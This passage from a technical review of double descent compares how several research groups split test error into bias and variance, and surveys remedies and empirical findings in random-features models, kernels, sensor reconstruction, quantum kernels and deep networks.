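Adlam and Pennington avoid choosing an order by measuring each source separately. To find the variance due to the first layer alone, they average the prediction over all training sets, then take the variance of that average across first layers. To find the variance due to the data alone, they average the prediction over all first layers, then take the variance of that average across training sets. The rest of the total variance is the interaction between the two. For the product uv, the first two terms are 0 and the interaction is 1.

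The interaction can be estimated by training four models, one for each combination of two first layers and two training sets. If fij is the prediction with first layer i and training set j, the interaction is a quarter of the mean square of

f11 + f22 − f12 − f21

The interaction term is zero whenever the contributions of the first layer and the data add. It also cannot be negative, so each term can be read as a share of the variance. Statisticians call this method analysis of variance, or ANOVA. Adlam and Pennington prove that it is the only split into non-negative terms that treats all the sources alike and remains consistent when one averages over some of them.

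Separating the data into inputs and label noise gives three sources of variance and seven terms. Two of these terms, for noise alone and for noise combined with the first layer, are zero in the limit of large size. Of the other five, only the interaction between the first layer and the training inputs and the interaction of both with the label noise diverge at the threshold. The first of these doesn't involve label noise, so the peak can appear without it. Adlam and Pennington write that label noise "exacerbates but does not cause" double descent.

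Close to the threshold, the two diverging terms are in the ratio of ρ to σ0², so label noise can still dominate when the features suit the target well. The main example in their paper uses the smooth function tanh for φ, 16 samples per input dimension and a noise variance of 0.01. The misfit ρ at the threshold is then only about 0.005, so label noise causes roughly two thirds of the peak.

Averaging the predictor over either training sets or first layers gives an error with no peak, so the divergence must be in the interaction between the two. Below the threshold, averaging over training sets with the first layer fixed gives the best possible output weights for that layer, whose error is r. Above the threshold, averaging over first layers with the training set fixed gives the predictor with infinitely many features, whose expected error is C. Bagging and ensembling use this kind of averaging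 to remove the divergence in practice.

Lin and Dobriban (2020), in *What Causes the Test Error?*, independently reached similar conclusions with different mathematics. The first layer of their simplest model is linear. It projects the input onto random perpendicular directions, so the model cannot fit any component of the target outside them. Their example has 0.8 features per input dimension, which gives a misfit of 0.2, compared with a label noise variance of 0.09. The interaction between the training samples and the first layer was the largest variance term at the threshold, both in theory and in simulations averaged over five runs. Features that miss part of the target are therefore enough to produce the effect, even without a nonlinear activation.

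### A textbook bias that stays finite

Rocks and Mehta solve the same model, taking the bias and variance over training sets with the first layer fixed. Below the threshold, this bias equals the misfit r. The bias falls steadily as features are added, on both sides of the threshold and without a jump between them. The variance rises to infinity at the threshold and then decreases. The model therefore shows the classical trade-off between bias and variance below the threshold, while above it both decrease.

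The table below compares the three definitions of bias for ReLU features with a linear target, three samples per input dimension and no ridge penalty. The labels are noiseless, so the bias over label noise equals the total test error.

| Features per sample, N/P | Bias over label noise | Bias over training sets, first layer fixed | Bias over training sets and first layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.096 |
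| 0.9 | 1.63 | 0.16 | 0.027 |
| 0.98 | 7.41 | 0.15 | 0.022 |
| 1.02 | 7.27 | 0.14 | 0.021 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.074 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 0.044 | 0.031 | 0.021 |

The last two columns approach each other to the right of the threshold because the choice of first layer matters less as the number of features grows, and does not matter at all with infinitely many features.

Rocks and Mehta say the peak can appear without label noise because biased models can "interpret signal as noise". They illustrate this with ordinary linear regression at its interpolation threshold. With noiseless labels, the fitted relationship along the most weakly sampled direction was close to the true one when the target was linear, but far too steep when the target was a tanh curve. In both models they study, the test error can diverge without label noise only if the bias is not zero.

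Bias therefore has a different role here than in the table's first column. For Mei and Montanari, the diverging error is itself bias. For Rocks and Mehta, the bias is finite and only 0.14 at the threshold, but it causes the variance to diverge because the nearly singular kernel matrix amplifies the effect of that misfit without limit.

### Differences in definition and real disagreements

The groups all have the same total error in view and count its parts differently. In the noiseless example at N = 1.02P, there are four parts:

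| Part of the test error | Size | Mei and Montanari | d'Ascoli and colleagues | Rocks and Mehta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error of the average over everything | 0.021 | Bias | Bias | Bias |
| First layer alone | 0.12 | Bias | Initialisation variance | Bias |
| Training inputs alone | 0.007 | Bias | Sampling variance | Variance |
| First layer and inputs together | 7.12 | Bias | Initialisation variance | Variance |

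With noisy labels there would be further parts, which all three count as variance. Adlam and Pennington keep every row separate.

Whether the bias diverges therefore depends only on how it is defined. Adlam and Pennington object that a bias with a peak is hard to read as a measure of a model's wrong assumptions, since these should matter less as the model gains capacity. They also acknowledge that Mei and Montanari's definition has the advantage of giving exactly zero variance when there is no label noise. If one trains a single model on a single dataset with accurate labels, remeasuring the labels will not reduce the error, so the bias over label noise is the whole error and diverges with it. The bias over solutions is the same in this case, because it too is the whole error of the minimum-norm fit.

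D'Ascoli and colleagues overstate the role of initialisation when they write that initialisation variance alone is responsible for the divergence in Mei and Montanari's bias. Rocks and Mehta hold the first layer fixed when they compute the variance, and the same divergence appears there as variance over training sets. The two sets of formulas are compatible, but the size of the error depends on how the first layer and the training inputs fit together, so the divergence can't be attributed to either alone.

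Papers also disagree about whether extra features make the model more expressive beyond the threshold. D'Ascoli and colleagues infer from their constant bias that extra features no longer do so, while Rocks and Mehta infer the opposite from a bias that keeps falling. The misfit r settles the question for a single network because it directly measures how well the best output weights can reproduce the target. In the example, r falls from 0.14 at N = P to 0.012 at N = 10P, so the extra features do make the network more expressive. The constant bias describes the average over all first layers, which already includes infinitely many features.

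## What lowers, moves or removes the peak

The divergence comes from the factor 1/s, where s is a small singular value of the training inputs or features. Some remedies limit this factor, and others average fits whose small singular values lie in different directions. The structure of the data and the model can also move the peak, remove it or add more peaks.

### A ridge penalty

Ridge regression minimises the training error plus a cost on the length of the weights:

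Σμ (f(xμ) − yμ)² + (λ/N0)|w|²

From here on λ is the ridge penalty, and the eigenvalues of XᵀX appear as s². The penalty adds λ to each of them before inversion. In the sum over singular directions, the factor 1/s that multiplies the label errors therefore becomes

s / (s² + λ)

For singular values s well above √λ, the ridge factor s/(s² + λ) is almost the same as 1/s. As s approaches zero, the factor goes to zero instead of infinity. Its largest value, at s = √λ, is 1/(2√λ), so no direction can amplify label errors by more than that.

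The penalty also shrinks the signal. Along each direction, the fit recovers only a fraction s²/(s² + λ) of the true weights, so it loses little where s is large and almost everything where s is small. But this loss can never exceed the true component, whereas the error from noise had no limit without the penalty.

In the earlier example with true weights (1, 1) and training inputs (1, 1) and (1, 0.9), the exact fit predicted −7.8 at the input (1, −1), where the target is 0. With λ = 0.1, the factor for the weak direction falls from 19.5 to 0.5. The weights become (0.90, 1.05) and the prediction becomes −0.15. The model no longer fits the training labels of 2.2 and 1.7 exactly. It predicts 1.96 and 1.85 instead, which are closer to the true targets of 2 and 1.9 than the labels are.

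### Early stopping and temperature

Stopping gradient descent early has nearly the same effect. Suppose training starts at zero weights and takes small steps on half the squared training error, and let t be the number of steps times the step size. The factor for a direction with singular value s is then

(1 − exp(−s²t)) / s

Strong directions converge quickly, while weak ones take a time of about 1/s². The factor is at most about 0.64√t, and the ridge factor is at most 0.5/√λ, so stopping at time t corresponds roughly to a penalty of λ = 1/t. In the example, stopping at t = 10 gives the weights (0.93, 1.08) and again a prediction of −0.15.

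Li and Sompolinsky compare early stopping to a positive temperature T in their posterior. For the single-layer model, the mean prediction at temperature T is

k0(x)ᵀ (K0 + T I)⁻¹ Y

where I is the identity matrix. This is ridge regression with λ = N0T/σ². It may seem odd that their error diverges at all, since their prior already favours short weight vectors. But in the cost function that defines the posterior, the term for the length of the weights is multiplied by T. At zero temperature it only decides between exact fits, and at the threshold there is just one exact fit left.

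A positive temperature does not always help. Li and Sompolinsky calculated the error at several temperatures for clustered inputs with random labels. The best temperature was zero at loads 0.1 and 0.25, and above zero at loads 0.75, 0.875 and 1. The low-load result makes sense because the labels are correct and the kernel matrix is far from singular. A test input is √0.9 times the centre of its cluster plus fresh noise, so an exact fit already predicts only 95% of the label on average, and a penalty would shrink the prediction further. Near the threshold, the fitted weights are so large that their response to the fresh noise dominates the error, so shrinking them reduces the error.

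The effect of a given temperature T depends on the network's depth. In a deep linear network, what matters is the size of T relative to the rescaled kernel matrix u0ᴸK0, so the effective temperature is T/u0ᴸ. If σ²(1 − α) is greater than 1, u0ᴸ grows exponentially with depth and a fixed temperature eventually has no effect. Deeper networks then need a higher temperature to reach their lowest error.

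### A posterior that allows for the noise

In the posterior density, T is the assumed variance of the label errors, so the natural choice is T = σ0², their true variance. The posterior is then correct if the true weights also have the variance that the prior assumes. For a target of unit strength and σ0² = 0.1, this means σ² = 1 and T = 0.1.

For such a matched posterior, the bias and variance over solutions are equal on average. Given the training set, the true weights have the same distribution as a draw from the posterior. The bias measures how far the true weights lie from the posterior mean, and the variance measures how far the posterior draws lie from it, so the two mean squared distances are the same.

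Let E be this common value. For large problems with Gaussian inputs it satisfies

1/E = 1 + α0/(σ0² + E)

The left side is the posterior precision of a single weight. The prior contributes 1 and the data contribute the rest. E is added to σ0² because uncertainty about the other weights affects the estimate of this one in the same way as additional label noise. At load 1 the equation becomes E² + 0.1E − 0.1 = 0, so E ≈ 0.27.

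| Load α0 | Error without a penalty | Error with T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| 0.98 | 4.92 | 0.28 |
| 1 | infinite | 0.27 |
| 1.1 | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.14 |

These are errors of the average prediction, in the limit of large size. At load 1 that error is 0.27. A single draw from the posterior has twice the error, 0.54, because its variance adds another 0.27. The error of the average prediction can also be split into bias and variance over label noise (0.16 and 0.11) or over training sets (0.07 and 0.20), and none of these terms diverges.

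At load 0.99, the zero-temperature posterior had a bias over solutions of 9.91 and a variance of 0.01. The bias diverges while the variance vanishes because the posterior is calculated as if noisy labels were exact. If the labels are exact and the target is linear, zero temperature is the matched choice, and bias and variance are both 1 − α0. Changing only the width of the prior, as Hanin and Zlokapa do, does not correct the mismatch, because the bias at zero temperature does not depend on σ².

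The temperature does not need to be exact, which helps because the noise level is rarely known exactly. At load 1, the error is 0.50 when the temperature is ten times too low and 0.46 when it is ten times too high. At T = 0.001, a hundred times too low, the error is 1.5, which is worse than always predicting zero but still finite.

### Can tuning guarantee a curve without a peak?

In the table, the error with T = 0.1 falls at every step. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues proved a general result of this kind in *Optimal regularization can mitigate double descent* (2021). In certain linear regression models with isotropic inputs (inputs with no preferred direction), the test error of ridge regression with the best penalty never rises as the number of samples or the size of the model grows. They also found in experiments that tuning the penalty can mitigate double descent in more general models,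 including neural networks.

For Gaussian noise and Gaussian inputs with no preferred direction, an extra sample cannot raise the expected error of ridge regression with a matched penalty. The error depends on the true weight vector only through its length, so it equals the average error over targets drawn from a Gaussian prior of matching variance. When the penalty is matched to that prior and the noise, the ridge prediction is the posterior mean, which has the lowest mean squared error of any predictor for those targets. An extra sample cannot raise this minimum because a predictor could ignore it.

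The argument requires the penalty to match the problem, and it does not cover inputs with a more complicated structure. *The Zero Pattern of a Design Matrix Drives Multiple Descent* groups the theorem with results for samples that all come from the same distribution, with a well-conditioned covariance matrix. It is less clear what tuning achieves when different samples vary along different directions.

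### Averaging many fits

Averaging predictions can lower the peak without any penalty, but only if the fits differ in the part of the error that is large.

All solutions to one fixed linear problem share the same amplified noise, so averaging them in an ensemble of any size does not reduce the bias over solutions. The same is true of deep linear networks.

The random features model is different because a new first layer changes the features themselves, and much of the diverging error comes from the interaction between the first layer and the training data. In the noiseless example with 1.02 features per sample, where the error was 7.27, averaging K networks with independent first layers, all trained on the same data, divides every part of the error that depends on the first layer by K:

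0.028 + 7.24/K

Averaging ten networks gives an error of 0.75, and averaging infinitely many gives 0.028. If the networks share one first layer and are trained on K independent training sets, the error of their average is 0.14 + 7.13/K. Its limit of 0.14 is higher than 0.028 because averaging over training sets cannot correct for features that the shared first layer lacks. At exactly one feature per sample, a single unpenalised network has infinite mean error, and so does the average of any finite number of them.

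Independent training sets are usually not available. Bagging imitates them by repeatedly drawing samples with replacement from the one training set, fitting a predictor to each draw, and averaging the fits. Each draw is usually as large as the training set, in which case it contains about 63% of the original samples, some more than once. A repeated sample adds no new condition to an exact fit, so for the linear predictor at load 1, each fit behaves as if the load were 0.63. For σ0² = 0.1, the error of each fit is then 0.54 instead of infinite.

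Averaging then helps further, since different resamples have different weak directions. Let δ be the load of each resample and c the load of the samples that two resamples share on average, here 0.63 and 0.40. The error of an infinite ensemble is

(1 − δ)²/(1 − c) + σ0² c/(1 − c)

which is 0.29, close to the 0.27 of the best ridge penalty. Ten resamples already reach 0.32.

But bagging also moves the peak. When the full training set has a load of about 1.58, each resample contains about N0 distinct samples, which puts the fit to that resample at the interpolation threshold. At this load, a single least-squares fit to all the data has an error of 0.17, whereas the mean error of any finite bagged ensemble diverges. Bagging therefore helps at the original threshold but does harm at a load where a single fit works well.

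### The penalty inside a nonlinear kernel

Averaging the network over infinitely many random first layers gives kernel regression. For ReLU features and large inputs, the nonlinear part of the features adds κ ≈ 0.36 times the identity matrix to the kernel. The average network is then equivalent to ridge regression on the raw inputs with T = 0.36, which explains the limiting error of 0.028 in the example.

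Liu, Liao and Suykens (2021), in *Kernel regression in high dimensions*, apply the same idea to a broad class of kernels. A kernel is a function that assigns a similarity to each pair of inputs, and the table of these similarities takes the place of K0. When the inputs have many dimensions, the kernel matrix is close to

β XᵀX/N0 + γ I

plus a constant that is the same for every pair and, for some kernels, a small correction. The number γ is an implicit ridge penalty that depends on the shape of the kernel. For inputs whose coordinates have variance 1, the ordinary inner product x·x′/N0 has γ = 0. Its exponential, exp(x·x′/N0), has β = 1 and γ = e − 2 ≈ 0.72. This kernel can fit any number of distinct samples exactly, yet no eigenvalue of its matrix comes close to zero.

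The main term in their bound on the variance is proportional to

(1/N0) Σi μi/(b + μi)²

where the μi are the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix without the γ term, and b is the implicit penalty plus any explicit one. No eigenvalue contributes more than 1/(4b) to the sum. Liu and colleagues let the explicit penalty per sample shrink as the training set grows, but slowly enough that the total penalty usually still increases. How the variance bound then changes with sample size depends on how fast the eigenvalues decay and on how strong the penalty is:

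- With little or no penalty, it rises until the number of samples reaches the rank of the input matrix.
- With a moderate penalty, it rises and then falls, and its peak comes at a smaller sample size than the input dimension.
- With a strong penalty, it falls throughout.

The bound on the bias falls steadily with sample size in every case. Adding it to the bound on the variance can give a double descent, a single hump or a curve that only falls. These are upper bounds, so they describe the possible shapes of the error more reliably than its exact height. They also assume that the kernel can express the target function.

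### Several peaks in one dataset

A single linear model can also have several peaks. *The Zero Pattern of a Design Matrix Drives Multiple Descent* studies data in which some samples have no variance along some directions, so different parts of the data matrix can become nearly singular at different sample sizes.

Suppose there are 1,000 input coordinates and two equally large groups of samples. Group 1 samples vary along 450 private coordinates, group 2 samples vary along 100 private coordinates, and both vary along 100 shared coordinates. The remaining 350 are always zero. The error peaks at 900 samples, when group 1 has 450 samples to determine its 450 private coordinates. With fewer samples, group 1 can no longer determine these coordinates or help determine the shared ones. Group 2 must then determine its 100 private coordinates and the 100 shared ones alone, so the error peaks again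 at 400 samples, when group 2 has 200. The error does not peak at 1,000 samples, the nominal dimension, or at 650, the number of coordinates in use.

The general rule uses a graph that links each sample to every coordinate along which it varies. A matching pairs samples with linked coordinates, using each sample and coordinate at most once. If some largest possible matching leaves a coordinate out, the data do not determine that coordinate, and it can contribute to the bias. One then deletes all such coordinates and the samples linked to them. The variance diverges if the remaining graph contains a set of q coordinates linked to only q samples.

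Simulations with these proportions had peaks where the rule predicts. Giving group 2 more private coordinates moved its peak towards the other one, and the two peaks merged when the group had 350 private coordinates. Replacing the Gaussian inputs with heavy-tailed ones hardly changed the curves. In a control experiment, three groups of 50 samples had differently oriented covariance matrices, but each group had nonzero variance in every direction. The only peak was at 150 dimensions, the total number of samples. The paper conjectures that this holds in general when no direction has zero variance.

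Data augmentation can also produce extra peaks. One test used five copies of each of 100 Gaussian samples, with the coordinates randomly permuted within blocks of two or three and fresh label noise added. Augmentation increased the number of peaks in the error from one to several. Another test pooled 9,920 gene expression profiles with the same number of artificial profiles from a generative network. The network's last hidden layer had 1,024 units, so the artificial profiles varied along at most 1,024 directions, while the analysis used 6,144. The error had two peaks when averaged over 60 random training sets of each size. The labels in this test came from a linear rule with added noise, so the results show that such inputs can cause extra peaks, but not how common those peaks are in practice.

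All these results use a penalty that goes to zero as the dataset grows. A fixed ridge penalty would smooth the peaks out.

Structure can also remove the peak, as it did for McKelvey's perpendicular waves. In *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models*, Xu, Shen and Zhao (2026) show that the peak returns when waves are dropped at random. They start from D perpendicular waves measured at D points, then keep a random fraction of the points as samples and a random fraction of the waves as features. The target uses all D waves. With half the points and no noise, the squared error in the coefficients is 0.5 with all the waves, 2.5 with 60% of them and 25 with 51%. If the model keeps all the waves, the sampled rows are perpendicular whatever their number, and there is no peak even with noisy labels. If waves are dropped at random, the rows are no longer perpendicular and the model cannot explain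 part of the target.

### Reconstructing a field from a few sensors

The same peak appears when engineers reconstruct a large field from a few measurements. A reduced-order model describes the field as a combination of a few typical patterns, called modes, and engineers estimate the strength of each mode from the sensor readings. Each reading acts as a training sample and each mode as a parameter, so the threshold is where the number of sensors equals the number of modes.

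In *Origins and mitigation of double descent in reduced order modeling*, Klishin, Kutz and Manohar (2026) reconstructed weekly maps of sea surface temperature at 44,219 locations, using 100 modes and up to 200 sensors. They tried all 16 combinations of four choices: optimised or random sensor positions, maps with or without the patterns beyond the first 100 modes, noisy or exact readings, and estimation with or without a penalty. A peak appeared only without a penalty, and only if the readings contained noise or patterns that the model left out. When neither was present, 100 sensors were enough to reconstruct the maps perfectly.

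The error here is the root-mean-square error relative to the natural variation of the data, so a trivial reconstruction has an error of 1. With optimised sensors, the smallest eigenvalue dropped to about 10⁻⁷ near 100 sensors and the error rose to around 10. With random sensors, the error reached 10 at only 24 sensors, because the 24th happened to be at a location where the 100 modes hardly vary, which produced an eigenvalue of about 10⁻⁸. At 100 sensors the error exceeded 100. With the same random positions, a ridge penalty scaled to the known strength of each mode brought the error below 0.5 after just a few sensors.

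The two placements fail for different reasons. One bad sensor can create a small eigenvalue by itself, which a better location avoids. But any set of sensors runs out of nearly perpendicular directions as the number of sensors approaches the number of modes, so careful placement delays the peak without preventing it. Klishin and colleagues also varied the strength of the penalty. The peak returned when the penalty was too weak. Too strong a penalty raised the whole curve, though it still fell. As in the linear example, the penalty's order of magnitude mattered more than its exact value.

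Discrete empirical interpolation, a common method for speeding up simulations, often sets the number of measurement points equal to the number of modes, which is the worst choice without a penalty. In the second case, a nonlinear wave equation, the theory predicts a relative error of around a million when the two numbers are equal, there are more than four modes, and the measurement noise is only a thousandth of the signal. Some of the simulations that used the reconstructed term at every time step also diverged near this point. Using a penalty with fewer measurement points than modes gave lower errors and saved computation.

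### Quantum features

Quantum kernel methods encode each input in the state of a few qubits and use the overlap between two such states as the kernel. The prediction is then linear in the entries of the state's density matrix. For n qubits, this matrix has up to 4ⁿ independent real entries, and their number sets the model's capacity.

Kempkes, Ijaz and colleagues (2025), in *Double descent in quantum kernel methods*, simulated quantum kernel models with n qubits on synthetic data, pictures of clothing and California house prices. On all three datasets, the test error peaked when the number of samples reached 4ⁿ. Switching to a projected kernel, which keeps the state of each qubit but discards the correlations between qubits, reduced the capacity to 3n + 2 and moved the peak there. For five qubits, this lowers the threshold from 1,024 samples to 17. The proof assumes Gaussian inputs and large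 size, but the peaks also appeared on real data.

Kempkes and colleagues also used three qubits to repeat the removal experiments of Schaeffer and colleagues. The peak shrank when they deleted small singular values or restricted the test inputs to the leading directions, and it disappeared when they used labels that the model could reproduce exactly.

Their simulations calculate the kernel exactly, but a real device estimates each feature from a limited number of repeated measurements, called shots. *Shaping double descent in quantum extreme learning through model design* studies the effect of the resulting noise. A quantum extreme learning machine passes the input through a fixed quantum circuit and trains only a linear readout of the measurements, much as a random features model trains only its output weights. With m shots per feature, the noise adds the measurement variance divided by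 m to the diagonal of the feature covariance matrix. If the eigenvalues range from 1 to 10⁻⁶ and every feature has measurement variance 1, the noise from 1,000 shots per feature lowers the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue from a million to about a thousand.

Multiplying the inputs by a larger factor before encoding them also reduces this ratio, as does encoding them repeatedly in successive layers of the circuit. Both methods give the features higher frequencies, which makes them less alike. In simulations with 16 qubits, both lowered the error in overparameterised models. Using fewer shots also lowered this error and the main peak, but this works only while the covariance matrix is badly conditioned. Once the matrix is no longer badly conditioned, the noise only makes the features less accurate.

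In a circuit with strongly correlated features, exact measurements produced a second peak away from the point where the numbers of features and samples are equal. Measuring with few shots suppressed this second peak but not the main one. Measurement noise therefore acts only partly like a ridge penalty. Ridge regression adds the same constant to every eigenvalue of the matrix computed from the training set, which keeps them all away from zero. Measurement noise adds a different random error to each entry of the feature matrix, and when that matrix is square, the noisy version still tends to have a singular value close to zero.

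## What trained networks and real data show

The exact results so far cover models that are linear in their inputs or in a fixed set of features. In an ordinary neural network, training also changes the features, so capacity is hard to measure and several different predictors can fit the data equally well. Most experiments on such networks report only the total test error. The few that separate bias from variance suggest that the peak found in the linear model also appears in these networks, but that solutions near the threshold do not agree as closely.

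### ReLU networks near their capacity

Li and Sompolinsky also simulated networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs). Their theory is not exact for these networks, so they adapted it with a guess, replacing K0 with the kernel matrix of an infinitely wide ReLU network and keeping a single scale u0 for the effect of finite width. In the adapted theory, width affects only the variance, as in deep linear networks.

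The guess worked well for networks that could easily fit their data. For a network with one hidden layer and 100 samples in 400 dimensions, it matched the simulations down to about ten hidden units. It also worked for 200 samples in 100 dimensions, twice as many as a linear network could fit. It failed for networks with more than about five hidden layers.

To reach the threshold, Li and Sompolinsky reduced the input dimension N0 to 20 and used P = 300 samples. A network with N hidden units then has 20N first-layer weights and N output weights, so the parameters outnumber the samples from N = 15 onwards. They put the threshold at roughly N = P/N0 = 15. The test error peaked near this width in all three tasks they tried: a noisy linear target, random labels for clusters of inputs, and telling handwritten zeros from ones after a random projection to 20 dimensions. Because the peak appears as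 the network widens, it counts as genuine double descent by their definition.

Their approximation has no such peak. It agrees with the simulations at large widths but fails as N decreases towards 15, where a single scale no longer describes how training changes the kernel. The lowest error was to the left of the peak for the linear target, which a small network can express, and to the right for the other two tasks.

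In linear networks, the variance over solutions is zero on the underparameterised side of the peak, but in the ReLU networks it stayed above zero there at every width except N = 1.

### Why several best fits remain

If two linear predictors both minimised the squared training error but gave different outputs on some training input, their average would also be a linear predictor and would have a lower training error, because the square of the average of two different numbers is less than the average of their squares. This is impossible, so all linear predictors that minimise the error give the same outputs on the training inputs. If those inputs span the input space, the predictors are the same everywhere.

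The argument fails for ReLU networks because the average of two networks with N hidden units may need 2N units. For example, a single unit without a bias term can be trained on two inputs, 1 and −1, both labelled 1. One best fit equals x for positive x and zero otherwise, so it is right at the first input and wrong by 1 at the second. Its mirror image fits equally well, but at the new input x = 2 the two fits predict 2 and 0. Their average, |x|/2, halves the total squared training error, but no single unit can compute it.

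An exact tie like this depends on the symmetry of the two samples. With more units there are more ways to share the inputs among them, and Li and Sompolinsky attribute the variance to such ties. But their simulations ran at a small positive temperature, so some of the variance could come from fits slightly worse than the best.

As in deep linear networks, some changes to the weights of a ReLU network leave its predictions unchanged and so add nothing to the variance. Huang and Deng describe two: swapping two hidden units, and multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive number while dividing its outgoing weights by the same number.

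### Deep double descent

Physicists observed the peak in deep networks around the time it was named. In *A jamming transition from under- to over-parametrization affects generalization in deep learning*, Spigler, Geiger and colleagues (2018) compared the threshold to jamming, the point at which loose grains pack tightly enough to lock in place. As they added parameters, the test error fell, rose to a sharp cusp at the transition, and then fell slowly towards a limit. The cusp disappeared when they stopped training early.

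Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, looked for the same curve in architectures that practitioners used at the time. They trained ResNet18s (18-layer image networks with shortcuts between layers), plain five-layer convolutional networks, and transformers for translation, and varied the size of each network by scaling its width. For the image networks, they used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. Training was long, with 4,000 passes through the data for the ResNets.

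Nobody could calculate the capacity of these networks, so Nakkiran and colleagues defined it by experiment. The effective model complexity of a training procedure is the largest number of samples on which its average training error is close to zero, in practice at most 0.1. This complexity depends on the data and the length of training as well as the architecture. They conjectured that any change that raises the complexity lowers the test error if the complexity is well below or well above the number of training samples, but may raise or lower the test error if the two are close.

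The experiments supported the conjecture in many settings. Adding training samples, label noise or data augmentation, all of which make an exact fit harder, moved the peak to larger models. Longer training raises the effective complexity of a fixed network, and the test error of large networks accordingly fell, rose and fell again during a single training run. The conjecture is loose, though, because it doesn't specify the width of the critical interval, and any outcome inside that interval is consistent with it.

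More training samples could also raise the test loss. Nakkiran and colleagues trained transformers to translate German into English with either 4,000 or 18,000 samples. The larger training set usually gave a lower test loss, but it also moved the peak in test loss to larger models. At some model sizes, the transformer trained on 4.5 times as much data therefore had a higher test loss. The effect was milder in convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, where two or four times as many samples brought no improvement at some model sizes.

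All these curves show total test error or loss, so the study does not establish whether bias or variance causes the peak. Nakkiran and colleagues suggested, borrowing an explanation from linear models, that at the threshold there is "effectively only one model that fits the train data", and that this model is very sensitive to noise.

### The role of label noise

Nakkiran and colleagues found that label noise strengthened every form of double descent they studied. At noise level p, each training label is correct with probability 1 − p and is otherwise a random wrong class. The error of ResNets on CIFAR-10 levelled off around the threshold without added noise, but peaked there with it. On CIFAR-100 and in translation, the error peaked even without added noise. These peaks are consistent with the result for random features, where a target that the model cannot express has the same effect as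 noisy labels.

*Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent* (2023) reports double descent for ResNet18s on CIFAR-10 even without added label noise. When 10% or 20% of the labels are noisy, the peak is higher and occurs at wider networks. In the linear model, noise changes only the height of the peak, because the capacity N0 is the same for all generic labels. A trained network fits regular labels more easily than random ones, so its threshold depends on the labels.

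The second descent during training seems to occur only above a minimum level of label noise. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) averaged results over ten random seeds for each width and noise level of a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10. Networks of at least the standard width showed the effect strongly when more than 2.5% of the labels were noisy. Below that level, it did not occur at any width. With 20% noise, the researchers also tried removing the smaller principal components, the directions along which the data vary least, and the effect disappeared when 100 or fewer components remained. These directions are the ones that amplify noise in linear regression, so this experiment is some of the best evidence that the same mechanism operates in deep networks.

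### Separate estimates of bias and variance

Measuring bias and variance over training sets requires training the same network on several training sets. The two main studies obtained these sets in different ways.

Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018), in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*, trained 50 networks with one hidden layer at each width, each on a different resample, drawn with replacement, of a single training set. On handwritten digits, both bias and variance fell as the network widened. Both fell even when the original training set had only 100 images, but the researchers had to tune the step size for each width. When they used the same step size for every width, the bias did not fall steadily.

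In a second experiment, Neal and colleagues separated the effects of the training set and the initial weights by training 100 networks per width, with ten sets of initial weights for each of ten training sets. The variance due to initial weights was substantial in underparameterised networks and fell with width in overparameterised ones. The variance due to the training set rose slowly with width and then levelled off. As in the random features model, this split depends on the order of averaging. But the variance due to initial weights has a clear meaning by itself, as the average spread of networks trained on the same data from different starting points.

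*Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* estimated bias and variance by splitting the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 into two random halves and training a ResNet34, a deeper relative of the ResNet18, on each. Half the squared distance between the two networks' predictions is an unbiased estimate of the variance, and subtracting it from the total error gives the bias. The researchers averaged over three random splits, so each width required six networks. The widths ranged from an eighth of the standard width to four times the standard.

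The bias fell steadily with width, while the variance rose to a peak and then fell. Without added label noise, the bias was much larger than the variance, so the total error fell without peaking. Adding label noise raised the variance enough to produce a peak in the total error, known as double descent. The bias and variance curves had the same shapes in other architectures and datasets. To check the precision of the estimates, the researchers repeated them on two separate parts of the data, and the results differed by 0.6% for the bias and 3% for the variance.

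These shapes match those of the random features model when the average is over training sets. The measured peak is finite, as expected for networks trained with weight decay, which is a ridge penalty on all the weights. The measurements don't test whether the bias over solutions diverges, because both the images and their labels differed between the two networks.

### Fluctuations from the initial weights

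*Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning* (Geiger et al., 2019) compares the output of individual fully connected networks beyond the peak with the average output over many initialisations. The typical distance between the two shrank as one over the fourth root of the number of parameters, so sixteen times as many parameters halved the distance and divided the variance by four.

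The paper derives this rate from the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a very wide network learns when its weights barely move. In a network of finite width, this kernel varies slightly with the random initial weights, which makes the trained output vary too. The theory predicts that the excess test error over an infinitely wide network shrinks as one over the square root of the number of parameters, and experiments on handwritten digits agreed with this. At fixed depth, the number of parameters grows as the square of the width, so the variance is inversely proportional to the width. In the random features model, the variance due to the first layer falls at the same rate far beyond the threshold.

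*A Phase Diagram for Deep Learning* (2020) concludes that the second descent is the gradual disappearance of this noise. Both papers find that averaging networks only slightly larger than the threshold gives nearly the best performance. Averaging could not do this in the linear model, where it leaves the large error in place. Deep networks of that size evidently still vary a good deal with initialisation, which is hard to reconcile with the suggestion that only one model fits the data there.

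The table compares what each study varied.

| Study | What changes between predictions | Bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Sompolinsky, ReLU networks | Weights, for one training set | Measured | Above zero to the left of the peak, except at N = 1 |
| Neal and colleagues | Resampled training sets; initial weights in a second experiment | Falls with width | Falls with width |
| *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* | Disjoint training sets | Falls with width | Rises, then falls |
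| *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning* | Initial weights | Not separated | Falls beyond the threshold |

### Counting parameters along two axes

The shape of some double descent curves may depend on what the horizontal axis measures. *A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2023) re-examined the experiments by Belkin and colleagues that did not use neural networks, and found that each curve combines two different ways of adding parameters.

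The clearest case is decision trees, which divide the inputs among leaves and predict the average label in each leaf. Along the original curve, a single tree first gains leaves. Once it is fully grown, the only way to add parameters is to average several trees. Varying only the number of leaves gives an ordinary U-shaped or L-shaped error curve, and adding only trees lowers the error throughout. The peak occurs where the experiment switches from adding leaves to adding trees, and Curth and colleagues could move or remove it by switching earlier. The boosting experiment also switched partway, from adding rounds of boosting to averaging independent models.

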